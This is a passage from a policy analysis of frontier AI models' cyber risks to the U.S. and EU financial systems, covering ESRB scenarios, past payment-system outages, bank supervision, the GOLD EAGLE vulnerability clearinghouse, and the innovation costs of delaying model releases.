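Defenders can also cause a simultaneous outage by accident. According to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026), banks that face too many critical flaws at once may have to choose between staying exposed and installing patches with less testing. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

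### Three scenarios from Europe

In an appendix to its July report, the ESRB imagines three ways in which frontier models could harm the EU's financial system.

| Scenario | Attackers | Main targets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual erosion of trust | Criminal gangs and state-linked thieves | Smaller banks, other financial firms and crypto companies | Authorities have to step in at one failing bank, and some crypto companies go bankrupt. Customers move their deposits to larger banks. The wider system keeps working. |
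| Strategic intelligence gathering | Highly capable states | Large banks, central banks and regulators | Spies gain lasting access to most of their targets within three months. Services continue, but European banks lose secrets and then business. |
| Coordinated disruption | A less advanced but still capable state, later joined by criminals and activists | Payment, clearing and settlement systems | Backup arrangements fail while disinformation spreads. The damage is severe and affects the whole system. |

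The ESRB attaches no probabilities to these scenarios and says they imply none. They are useful for seeing how harm might spread, but not as evidence that a crisis is likely.

Only the coordinated disruption is a financial crisis, and a lot has to go wrong for it to happen. A hostile state has to want the disruption and obtain a frontier model, intelligence agencies have to misjudge what the state will attack, and the backup systems have to fail. Most criminals do not want the disruption, because they need working payment systems to move what they steal.

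The erosion of trust seems much more plausible, since it requires only criminals who want money. It could still hurt the United States, which has thousands of small banks. Deposits might gradually move to the largest banks, making the system even more dependent on the few banks whose failure would do the most damage. However, the scenarios don't fully apply to the United States, because they assume that European institutions have no approved access to frontier models, whereas some large American banks have had it.

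### Does the good record still apply?

The best evidence that a cyberattack would not become a financial crisis is that past incidents stayed contained. Kotidis and Schreft studied a real, multiday attack on a technology company that serves many U.S. banks, but they don't disclose the company's name or the date. The company took its systems offline, and its clients lost their usual way of sending Fedwire payments.

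On the first and worst day, those clients sent 33 percent fewer payments than other banks did, and 46 percent less by value. Yet the attack disrupted only 0.32 percent of all Fedwire payments. It would have disrupted 0.7 percent if the clients had not switched to slower backup methods.

The shortage spread to banks that had nothing to do with the company. They received less money than usual and had to make up the difference elsewhere. Smaller banks tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest used their own reserves. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening, which gave banks more time to catch up, and the shortage stopped spreading.

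A software failure at the Bank of New York in 1985 and the attacks of September 11, 2001 both disrupted Fedwire payments and required the Federal Reserve to intervene. Trouble at Britain's main large-value payment system in 2023 and at its eurozone counterpart in February 2025 did not become a crisis, but Adrian and colleagues cite both incidents as signs that technical failures can reach core markets.

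The damage stayed small in the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, but for reasons that might not hold in another attack. The largest banks mostly escaped because they usually connect to Fedwire directly, which mattered a great deal because ten banks make 60 percent of Fedwire payments. A flaw in a common operating system might affect them too. The affected banks could also borrow from healthy banks, and their records were intact, so staff could send payments by hand. A simultaneous attack on many banks could leave them without healthy banks to borrow from, and corrupted records would make the manual methods much less useful.

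Still, the September 11 attacks disrupted many banks in lower Manhattan at once, and the CrowdStrike failure disrupted companies around the world on the same day. The financial system survived both, which is fairly strong evidence that a widespread outage need not cause a crisis if it is short and the authorities respond well.

There is much less evidence about the effects of an attack that corrupts data at several large banks, because that has never happened. The CrowdStrike update also didn't involve an opponent who watched the repairs and tried again. According to the ESRB, stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Cheap automated attacks could succeed more often and overlap more, so the past frequency of serious incidents may be a poor guide to the future.

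### Who pays for the damage

Even if a crisis is unlikely, banks may do too little to prevent one. Suppose a bank can spend $10 million to cut its chance of a major attack this year by one percentage point, and an attack would cost the bank $400 million and everyone else $2 billion. On average, the spending saves the bank only $4 million, less than it spent, but saves society as a whole $24 million. Economists call the cost that falls on others an externality, and it is the usual argument for regulation.

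Shared suppliers make the problem worse. Banks have little incentive to check the security of a provider they share, just as they have little incentive to search shared software for flaws. Kotidis and Schreft add that the incentive is even weaker when the provider's security is hard to observe. Switching providers is also expensive, so a provider has less reason to fear losing customers over poor security.

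Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a similar result with a mathematical model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In the model, connected firms spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how much of the system a firm's failure can reach. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, so firms have to reduce their dependence on any single AI model beforehand. The paper is mainly about AI agents built on the same model. It supports the logic of the argument, but its numbers are illustrative and don't measure the actual shortfall.

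There is better evidence that software flaws impose costs on other companies. In *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?*, Ottonello and Rizzo (2024) linked newly discovered flaws to the companies that made the software and to their customers. Exposed customers suffered more cyberattacks, invested less and had slower sales growth. Investors were slow to react, so falling share prices may do little to make careless software makers improve.

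The total cost is much less certain. Eling, Haeusle and colleagues (2026) report that extreme cyber losses at financial institutions have quadrupled since 2017. That trend began long before Mythos, so frontier models cannot explain most of it. Such figures also tend to cover the victim's losses but not those of other banks and their customers, which matter most for systemic risk.

An AI developer did not write the flawed code and does not run the bank's systems, so it is one step further from the damage than a software maker or a bank. Like them, it would probably pay only a small part of a large loss, which gives it a reason to test too little before release. But that reason is not overwhelming, since Anthropic gave up revenue to hold Mythos back.

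Developers do not collect all the benefits of their models either. When a model finds a flaw in a free software library, everyone who uses the library becomes safer once the maintainers fix it, and most of them pay the model's developer nothing. Without government action, a developer may therefore do too little to help defenders as well as too little to stop attackers. The externality argument is a good reason for the government to act, but it supports paying for software scans at community banks as much as it supports delaying a release.

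## What have U.S. financial authorities done, and do bank rules cover the risk?

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic unveiled Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of some of the largest U.S. banks to warn them about it. Since then the financial authorities have relied mainly on persuasion and voluntary schemes. They have binding powers over banks and some of the services banks buy, but not over an AI developer's decision to release a model.

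### The meeting of 7 April

Three days later, Bloomberg was the first to report that Bessent and Powell had called the meeting at Treasury's headquarters at short notice to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The chief executives they called included Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so the short notice is weaker evidence of alarm than it seems.

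The guest list and agenda come from anonymous sources. So does the claim that Powell attended because of concern about systemic risk, and that this had nothing to do with the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. The Federal Reserve and the banks declined to comment. The best on-the-record confirmation is a television interview in which Kevin Hassett answered a question about the meeting without disputing that it had happened. There is little doubt that the meeting took place, but what Bessent and Powell said there is much less certain.

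Bloomberg did not report any order, deadline or new rule. The banks that were called are all ones that regulators class as systemically important, so the thousands of smaller banks had to learn about the risk in other ways.

### What supervisors can already require

The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) describes standards that require every bank to run an information security programme to protect customer information against anticipated threats. The standards are general enough for an examiner, without a new rule, to ask how a bank would cope with attackers who have a model like Mythos and to require changes if the answer is poor.

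A bank must also tell its main federal regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of deciding that it has had one. A company that provides services to banks must warn the affected banks as soon as possible if an incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, those services for four hours or more. Regulators require banks to hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational risks. This capital absorbs losses, but it doesn't help a bank restore its records.

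Supervisors also have some power over banks' suppliers. Under the Bank Service Company Act, the OCC examines certain services that outside companies provide to banks, and it often does so jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. Examiners can therefore inspect a company that runs the core software of hundreds of banks, where a shared flaw could do the most damage.

These powers depend on a connection to a bank. If a bank pays an AI developer to screen its payments for fraud, supervisors can ask how the bank chose the developer and how it checks the results, and they may be able to examine the service itself. But if a thief uses the same model to attack a bank that has never dealt with the developer, bank examiners have no service to examine. Supervisors could tell banks to stop buying the model, but the thief could still use it.

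### Lighter supervision

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argues that the administration is weakening these powers just as banks need them most. In a letter to Bessent on 3 June (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she criticised cuts to examination staff and a proposal by the OCC and FDIC to narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the main legal ground for ordering a bank to change its behaviour. Under the proposal, examiners could act only if material financial harm from a weakness was likely, not just possible.

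If examiners find that a bank takes 60 days to patch its servers, but nobody has attacked it yet, they might struggle to show that serious harm is likely. Warren is right that this would be harder to prove for a cyber weakness than for a portfolio of bad loans. However, the proposal accepts that cybersecurity deficiencies can qualify, and frontier models strengthen the examiners' case. If attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, a 60-day delay is much more likely to lead to serious harm than it was two years ago.

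The OCC has also proposed raising the threshold for its stricter standards on risk management and board oversight from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. Only a handful of banks are that large.

The case for lighter supervision is that examiners can spend less time on paperwork and more on serious weaknesses. That could work, but only if the agencies keep enough examiners who understand software. Warren's letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent.

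Warren asked eight questions and wanted answers by 16 June:

- Had Treasury analysed the causes of data breaches at financial institutions since January 2025?
- Had it assessed how the "unsafe or unsound" proposal would affect cyber risk?
- Had Mythos changed its guidance to the OCC and FDIC about that proposal?
- Did it plan stronger rules or supervision against the most common attacks, including those through suppliers?
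- Had it studied the effects of staff cuts at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency?
- Did it monitor how banks check their suppliers, and what had it done about banks' dependence on the same ones?
- Had it reviewed the rules on how often banks scan for flaws and test their defences?
- What had it done to protect banks from attacks that use zero-days?

The government's vulnerability clearinghouse, which opened six weeks later, mostly concerns the last of these and does little to settle the questions about supervision.

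### The guidance that leaves out generative AI

On 17 April, ten days after the meeting, the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money by relying on a faulty model, such as one that overvalues its loans. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies explained that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

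This exclusion mostly doesn't weaken the defences against Mythos, because model-risk guidance covers the models that a bank uses, not those an attacker uses. The exclusion matters more when a bank uses AI agents in its operations, including its security. An agent that writes and installs a faulty patch could stop payments, just as a careless engineer could.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to drop a framework that did not fit large language models but wrong not to replace it. Under the old guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. That is hard to arrange when several agents work together and one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. Examiners can still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, because the general standards on safety and soundness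 still apply, but the bank has no official description of a good answer.

A bank may be able to adopt an AI security tool without putting it through checks designed for credit models. But a cautious bank may wait until it knows what examiners expect, and small banks have the fewest lawyers and specialists to work that out.

The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. In July she said she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation in banking (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

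### FSOC's turn towards growth

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has also put more weight on innovation. Its AI working group is meant to look for ways AI can promote financial stability and to monitor the risks. FSOC and Treasury held four roundtables with industry in the first half of the year. After the third, on 27 April, Treasury said the discussions would inform recommendations "to address barriers to innovation".

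FSOC discussed cybersecurity in its quarterly review of financial stability in July, at the same meeting where the working group reported. But the official summary of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), lists no separate item on AI. Members heard about household finances, fraud and efforts to simplify bank supervision.

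At the April roundtable, companies asked for more consistent rules on reporting cyber incidents. A publicly traded national bank, for example, has 36 hours to tell the OCC about a serious incident, and four business days to tell investors once it decides that the incident is material. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 adds a 72-hour deadline for reports to CISA, under rules that CISA has to write. Each deadline starts from a different event, and the staff who file the reports may also be trying to stop the attack.

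The companies also wanted reporting to be "non-punitive". This is reasonable, because a bank that expects a penalty has a reason to delay its report, and other banks need the warning quickly. But a blanket promise of no penalties would also protect banks that had ignored known flaws for months. Regulators could instead promise not to use the report itself as evidence, but still punish negligence they discover in other ways.

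Several companies complained that their suppliers adopt AI tools without telling them. The companies had even less control over their suppliers' suppliers. A bank cannot manage a risk it does not know it has, so this seems to be a stronger reason to add rules than to cut them.

By law, FSOC can designate a nonbank company for Federal Reserve supervision only if at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets are financial. AI developers fail that test, so this power would not help much with them. In July FSOC was still working on new guidance for such designations, but guidance cannot change the statutory threshold. If an AI company built a large payments business, FSOC might be able to designate that subsidiary, as it did with General Electric's lending arm in 2013. The subsidiary would then face rules on matters such as capital and liquidity, but the parent could still release its models as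 it liked.

FSOC can also recommend that regulators set stricter standards for a financial activity. It could use this power to press for better security at banks, but again not to delay an AI model's release.

### How GOLD EAGLE works

The most concrete federal response for banks is GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the president's June order told Treasury to set up. The White House (2026) announced its launch in mid-July. Treasury runs it with help from the Pentagon and CISA. Officials have published few details, but in outline it works like this:

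1. The clearinghouse coordinates who scans which software, so that companies don't all search the same code. Officials said the search would use closed models such as Mythos.
2. Anyone who finds a flaw can report it through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University hosted at the time of the launch.
3. Software removes duplicate reports and helps to check that each flaw is real.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes.
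5. The clearinghouse sends fixes and instructions to the organisations that need them. At the launch, officials were still building a way to do this without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

CISA has since replaced VINCE with VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). GOLD EAGLE's reports presumably now go through VINCE-NT.

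The government can probably add the most by ranking which flaws to fix first. Suppose one flaw has the highest severity score but is in a program that few companies use, while another has a middling score but is in software that processes payments for 300 banks. If intelligence agencies know that a hostile state is studying the payment software, which a volunteer maintainer could not know, the second flaw should be fixed first.

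According to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August. Organisations cannot investigate every flaw that AI finds, so a clearinghouse that only passed on more reports would make their problem worse.

Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) gathered security experts' views a month after the clearinghouse launched. They were most positive about its potential to tell people which patches matter, but doubted it would help much with scanning or checking. Independent researchers will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought worries about false reports were already a bit outdated because users of models like Mythos had become much better at filtering out such reports.

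### Why Treasury leads it, and what could go wrong

One reason for putting Treasury in charge is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Another is that Treasury already leads federal policy on the financial sector. But most of the flaws will be in general-purpose software, and the experts said Treasury lacked the skills to manage the work. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, said researchers and maintainers had decades of trust with the Carnegie Mellon team that coordinates disclosures and working relationships with CISA, but neither with Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security firm Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead.

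CISA's role in GOLD EAGLE partly answers this objection. A bigger difficulty may be a shortage of analysts, since telling the government about a flaw does not make it less dangerous while the report waits for review. Moussouris warned that the Carnegie Mellon team could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months.

A store of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target for hackers. Bank regulators recognise a similar danger in their own files. Two days after the launch, they said examiners could review a bank's most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to agency systems. They also promised to tell affected banks about a material breach within 72 hours, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). GOLD EAGLE instead gathers secrets in one place, so its benefits have to justify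 the extra risk.

Participation is voluntary, and companies have alternatives. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Linux Foundation has set up a similar programme with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Chainguard has another whose partners include JPMorgan Chase. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes a former government security chief who thought persuading companies to contribute could be one of the hardest parts.

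Banks have a particular reason to hesitate before reporting flaws in their own systems, because a report may give evidence to a regulator or to someone who later sues, a lawyer warns in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly protects companies from liability when they share such information, but Congress has been renewing it for only months at a time, and the current extension expires on 11 December 2026. Banks and other industries want an extension until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A senior White House official said at GOLD EAGLE's launch that it would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

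Taking part could also become less voluntary. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, expects that bank supervisors may come to see the use of GOLD EAGLE's information as part of sound risk management. A bank that ignored an urgent warning from the clearinghouse would then have to explain why at its next examination.

It is too early to say whether any of this is working. The launch announcement said that GOLD EAGLE had begun to receive and rank flaws but gave no figures, and Treasury does not seem to have published results since. A count of reports would not be very informative anyway, because AI makes them easy to produce. More useful measures would be how long a serious flaw takes to get from report to patch, and how many banks have installed the patch a week later. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody will know whether the programme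 helped.

### Is it cheaper to strengthen the banks?

Opponents of restrictions on AI models often argue that the government should instead strengthen security at targets such as banks, because better security works whichever model the attacker uses. Much of the spending on security would be worthwhile even if frontier models did not exist.

The reply is that many banks cannot do what the argument requires. Of the 961 banks that the OCC supervised in September 2025, 695 had less than $1 billion in assets. If a good security programme costs at least $500,000 a year, it would take a tenth of the profit of a bank with $500 million in assets, which might earn $5 million a year. For a bank a thousand times larger, the same sum would be one ten-thousandth of profit. Covering all 695 small banks would cost about $350 million a year. The country could afford that, but a rule that simply ordered each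 bank to pay could push some of them to sell themselves to larger ones.

Giving small banks access to the best models would solve only part of the problem. Project Glasswing's launch partners included only one bank, and participants at Treasury's April roundtable saw a need for test environments where smaller firms could experiment with AI. But a community bank with six technology staff may not have anyone free to act on what a model finds, and may gain more from a service that does the work for it. CISA offers banks scans of their internet-facing systems, with confidential advice on what to fix. According to Warren's letter, however, the agency lost almost a third of its staff in 2025.

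Shared suppliers are a harder problem, and large banks have it too. Warren's letter quotes a 2025 Federal Reserve staff paper that found nearly all major financial institutions share many critical cloud and cybersecurity services. A bank that can't easily switch suppliers also can't rely on the threat of a lawsuit, because contracts cap a supplier's liability at 12 months of fees, according to the American Banker essay. A bank that pays $2 million a year could therefore recover at most $2 million, however large its losses.

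In March, the security company Mandiant said patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Even a bank that installed every patch within an hour would have been exposed for that week. Banks can limit the damage in the meantime by dividing up their networks and keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach. Supervisors could reasonably insist on these measures first because they do not depend on a supplier.

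Strengthening banks is therefore probably the better investment over several years, but it is slow. A bank may need years to replace an old core system, while a new model can change attackers' abilities in a day. Delaying a model's release by a few weeks could do more good than harm if somebody uses the time to fix software. Suppliers usually do this work for small banks, so giving early access to the model to one company that runs software for 300 community banks would probably protect them better than giving it to a few of the banks.

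## What does regulation cost in innovation?

A few weeks' delay may be worthwhile if somebody uses the time to fix software, but it also has drawbacks. Regulation can slow innovation in five main ways, and each burdens different people.

| Channel | Who pays | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed use | Customers who wait for a better model, and the developer that cannot sell it yet | The value of a day's access, multiplied by the days lost |
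| Compliance costs | Developers, especially small ones, and their customers if prices rise | Spending on lawyers, audits and paperwork as a share of revenue |
| Uncertainty | Founders who cannot raise money, and investors who hold back | Investment before and after a rule changes, compared with places where it did not change |
| Projects never started | People who would have used the product and never learn what they missed | Numbers of new firms, products and patents, and surveys about abandoned plans |
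| Lost defensive use | Banks, software maintainers and depositors | Extra days that flaws stay open, and losses from attacks on those days |

Compliance costs are the easiest to measure because firms have the invoices. Much of the cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If audits and legal advice cost $2 million a year, a startup with $10 million in sales would spend a fifth of its revenue on them, while a company with $70 billion in sales would spend about 0.003 percent.

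Exempting small developers only partly solves this. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from the startup advocacy group Engine, points out that rules on the largest models also affect the startups that build on them. A startup whose product needs a new model has to wait for the review to finish, even if no rule applies to the startup itself.

Uncertainty about a rule can do damage even when the rule turns out to be mild. A developer that knows a review will take 30 days can plan its launch around it. If the review could take 5 days or 90, the developer may put off signing contracts, hiring staff or building a data centre. The data centre is the biggest risk because the developer cannot recover the money spent on it if the rules turn out badly.

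Projects that never start are the hardest to count because nobody keeps a list of them. They also overlap with the other channels. A startup that drops a product because of legal costs would be counted in two rows of the table, so adding up all five rows would overstate the total.

### What a day of delay costs

The simplest estimate is:

**cost of delay = value of a day's access × days lost**

It is easy to overestimate both the value of a day's access to a new model and the number of days lost to a review. The value of a day's access is the difference between having the new model and having the next best one, which is usually much smaller than the difference between having AI and having none. The days lost can also be fewer than the days the review takes. For example, if a developer would have spent 21 days on its own safety tests anyway, and the government starts a 30-day test at the same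 time, the government's review delays release by only 9 days.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what a delayed release could cost the company. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). If the government used the full 30 days of pre-release access that the June order allows, and a release slipped by 30 days as a result, Anthropic would lose less than the $5.5 billion it takes in over 30 days, because its existing models would stay on sale.

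Suppose instead that the new model would have raised sales by 10 percent. Customers postpone half of that extra spending until the model arrives and spend another quarter of it with rival developers. I made up these shares to show how much the answer depends on them.

| What counts as lost | Total for 30 days |
|---|---|
| All of Anthropic's sales | $5.5 billion |
| Only the extra sales from the new model | $555 million |
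| The extra sales, minus those that customers postpone | about $280 million |
| The extra sales, minus those postponed and those that go to rivals | about $140 million |

At an interest rate of 6 percent a year, postponing $280 million in sales by a month would cost Anthropic about $1.4 million. If it lost the sales instead, it would save some computing costs, so its profit would fall by less than its revenue. But customers who go to a rival for a month might stay there for years, which would make the loss much larger.

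Revenue also leaves out most of what customers gain. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, describes a study of 5,179 customer support agents who resolved 14 percent more issues per hour with an AI assistant. If an agent costs $25 an hour, the extra work is worth $3.50 an hour. If the assistant costs 50 cents an hour, the employer gains $3 an hour, six times what the developer collects. A developer that considers only its own sales would therefore underestimate the loss from a delay, just as it would underestimate the damage from a bad release.

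That 14 percent compares AI with no AI, but a delay withholds only a new model's improvement over the previous one. Researchers also cannot rely on users to say what that improvement is worth. Rinehart cites a trial in which 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had cut their working time by 20 percent, when the tools had increased it by 19 percent. The trial used early-2025 tools, so it is poor evidence about current models, but people may still be bad at judging how much a tool helps them.

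The effect of a delay also depends on how businesses learn to use a new technology, which takes them a long time. Electricity began to spread through American factories in the 1890s but did not overtake steam until around 1920, because the largest gains required new factory layouts. If a bank is still working out how to use last year's model, waiting a month for the next one may make almost no difference. But if the bank can start learning only when the new model arrives, the wait delays all the later gains by a month.

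### What delay costs defenders

For a defender, a day's access to a model is worth the damage it would have prevented that day. Suppose a new model would let 1,000 community banks close a dangerous flaw, and each bank has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a $5 million attack until the flaw is closed. A 30-day delay in access would lead to three extra attacks on average, costing $15 million in total.

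This holds only if the attackers already have a model good enough to find the flaw. If they don't, the delay keeps the new model from them too, and an attack may be less likely during the wait than after the release.

It also assumes that someone could fix the flaw immediately. If maintainers are as far behind as they were in May, finding more flaws a month earlier mostly adds to their backlog. A delay harms defenders more once they can write, test and install patches quickly.

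A staged release avoids much of this loss because it delays access only for people outside the first group. Blocking a model for everyone, including trusted partners, prevents defensive use as well as every other use. Withdrawing a model that defenders already use could be worse, since they may have built their scanning around it.

### Rules that start at a certain size

Most of the good evidence on regulation and innovation comes from industries other than AI. French firms with 50 or more employees face extra labour rules, including requirements to set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this jump in duties at 50 employees to study how regulation affects innovation, which they measured with patents.

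"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" found that the share of French firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, the size at which additional labor rules apply. Because firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, the study also examined how firms responded when demand rose in their export markets. Growing demand usually leads firms to innovate more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less. They seem to have been reluctant to grow because they would then face the additional rules.

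Aghion and colleagues then fitted a model of the whole economy to these data. They estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7 percent, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The total loss is equivalent to at least 2.2 percent of consumption. The drop below the threshold is visible in the data, but the national figures depend on the model being right.

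The study's 5.7 percent figure doesn't apply to frontier AI, because OpenAI and Google cannot stay under 50 employees to avoid a rule, and a labour law is very different from a safety test. The study is more useful as a warning that if a law applies only above a certain level of revenue or computing power, some developers may stop just short of it.

The French rules reduced incremental innovation, meaning small improvements, but not radical innovation, a result that may matter more for frontier models. A firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to aim for something big enough to justify the cost. However, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that research on EU privacy law has found some firms shifting from radical products to incremental ones. The effect on innovation probably depends a lot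 on the type of rule.

### Europe's privacy law

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began applying it in May 2018. It limits how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Critics of AI regulation often cite it because it is recent and demanding and covers technology companies of every size.

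*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in young European technology companies with investment in similar companies in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the law took effect. Afterward, European companies had fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The effect was strongest for newer companies, those that work with data and those that sell to consumers. DCI, an advocacy group, put the fall at 26.1 percent in monthly deals and 33.8 percent in the average amount per deal.

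These numbers may overstate the global loss. If an investor moves $10 million from a Berlin startup to one in Boston, the gap between European and U.S. investment grows by $20 million, even though Europe loses only $10 million and the world total doesn't change. Some money does seem to have stayed in the United States. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that established U.S. investors became less likely to lead European funding rounds or to invest alone.

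The effects were much smaller between 2016 and 2018, when companies knew the law was coming but not how regulators would enforce it. If uncertainty were the main problem, investment should have fallen sharply in those two years. But many investors may not have been paying attention, since Google searches for the law jumped only when it took effect.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. When the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect, over a third of the available apps disappeared and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent.

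The number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers apparently couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law prevented successful apps as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that the lower rate of new launches would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32 percent.

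A survey of 650 German app developers is a rare attempt to count abandoned projects directly. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app but decided not to launch it. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true figures may be higher.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the app study probably overstates how many apps the law drove out. The study has no control group of similar apps that the law did not affect, and other changes to the app store could explain many of the disappearances. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps are hard to find, because the law protects EU residents wherever the developer is based. The survey suggests that GDPR did drive out some apps, but the claim that it removed a third of all apps is much less certain.

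The evidence from GDPR doesn't transfer well to a few very large developers. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite research covering 61 countries that found firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8 percent of their profits after GDPR. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT companies had no significant decline. A U.S. rule for frontier developers would probably not drive OpenAI or Anthropic out of business, but a rule that also covered the thousands of companies building on their models could have effects much more like GDPR's.

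### Approval before sale

Medical device regulation is a closer parallel to mandatory approval of AI models, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before they go on sale. The FDA classifies device types by risk and sometimes moves a type to a class with lighter rules. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers used FDA records, patents and insurance claims to study what happened after such moves. New technologies increased in number and quality, more firms entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Small and inexperienced firms accounted for much of the innovation.

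*FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the results in an earlier draft. In that draft, when a type of medical device moved from the strictest regulatory class to the middle one, patenting rose by 200 percent relative to comparison groups.

Severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase, and they declined both for mature technologies and where firms faced a greater risk of lawsuits. Rogers concludes that product standards and liability can partly replace review before sale.

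The evidence from medical devices is probably the best evidence that an approval scheme for AI could greatly reduce innovation. But the FDA presumably relaxes its rules for devices that it already understands and considers fairly safe, and nobody has long experience with the newest frontier model. Lawsuits are also a weaker substitute for review when the harm comes from an unidentified hacker. A faulty device injures one patient at a time, so the FDA can notice a pattern and act, but regulators may not have that chance if a model helps attackers hit many banks in one week.

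### Early evidence on AI rules

Research on the EU's AI Act has so far produced mixed results. After the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the number of new AI startups fell in the EU relative to the United States. Fear of the new rules could explain this, but the comparison runs to 2023 and includes the start of the ChatGPT boom, which may have helped American startups more. In healthcare, the announcement of the Act led to no lasting change in approvals of AI medical devices or in patents for AI health products.

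Both results concern companies that mostly use or adapt AI, and both cover years before the Act's main duties applied. There still seems to be no good estimate of what a government review of a frontier model costs per day. Developers could help by publishing how many days each review added to a release and which customers were waiting.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A delay can look very different for one developer than for the whole field, as a recent decision by Anthropic shows. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models behave as intended.

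No rule required Anthropic's delay, and Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it could last beyond January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the models already on sale are unaffected, so customers lose nothing immediately. They will be worse off later if the delay pushes back the next model's release.

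Pausing pretraining for six weeks could hurt Anthropic considerably. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading U.S. companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). The company's sales have also been postponed, and it has moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on more capable models.

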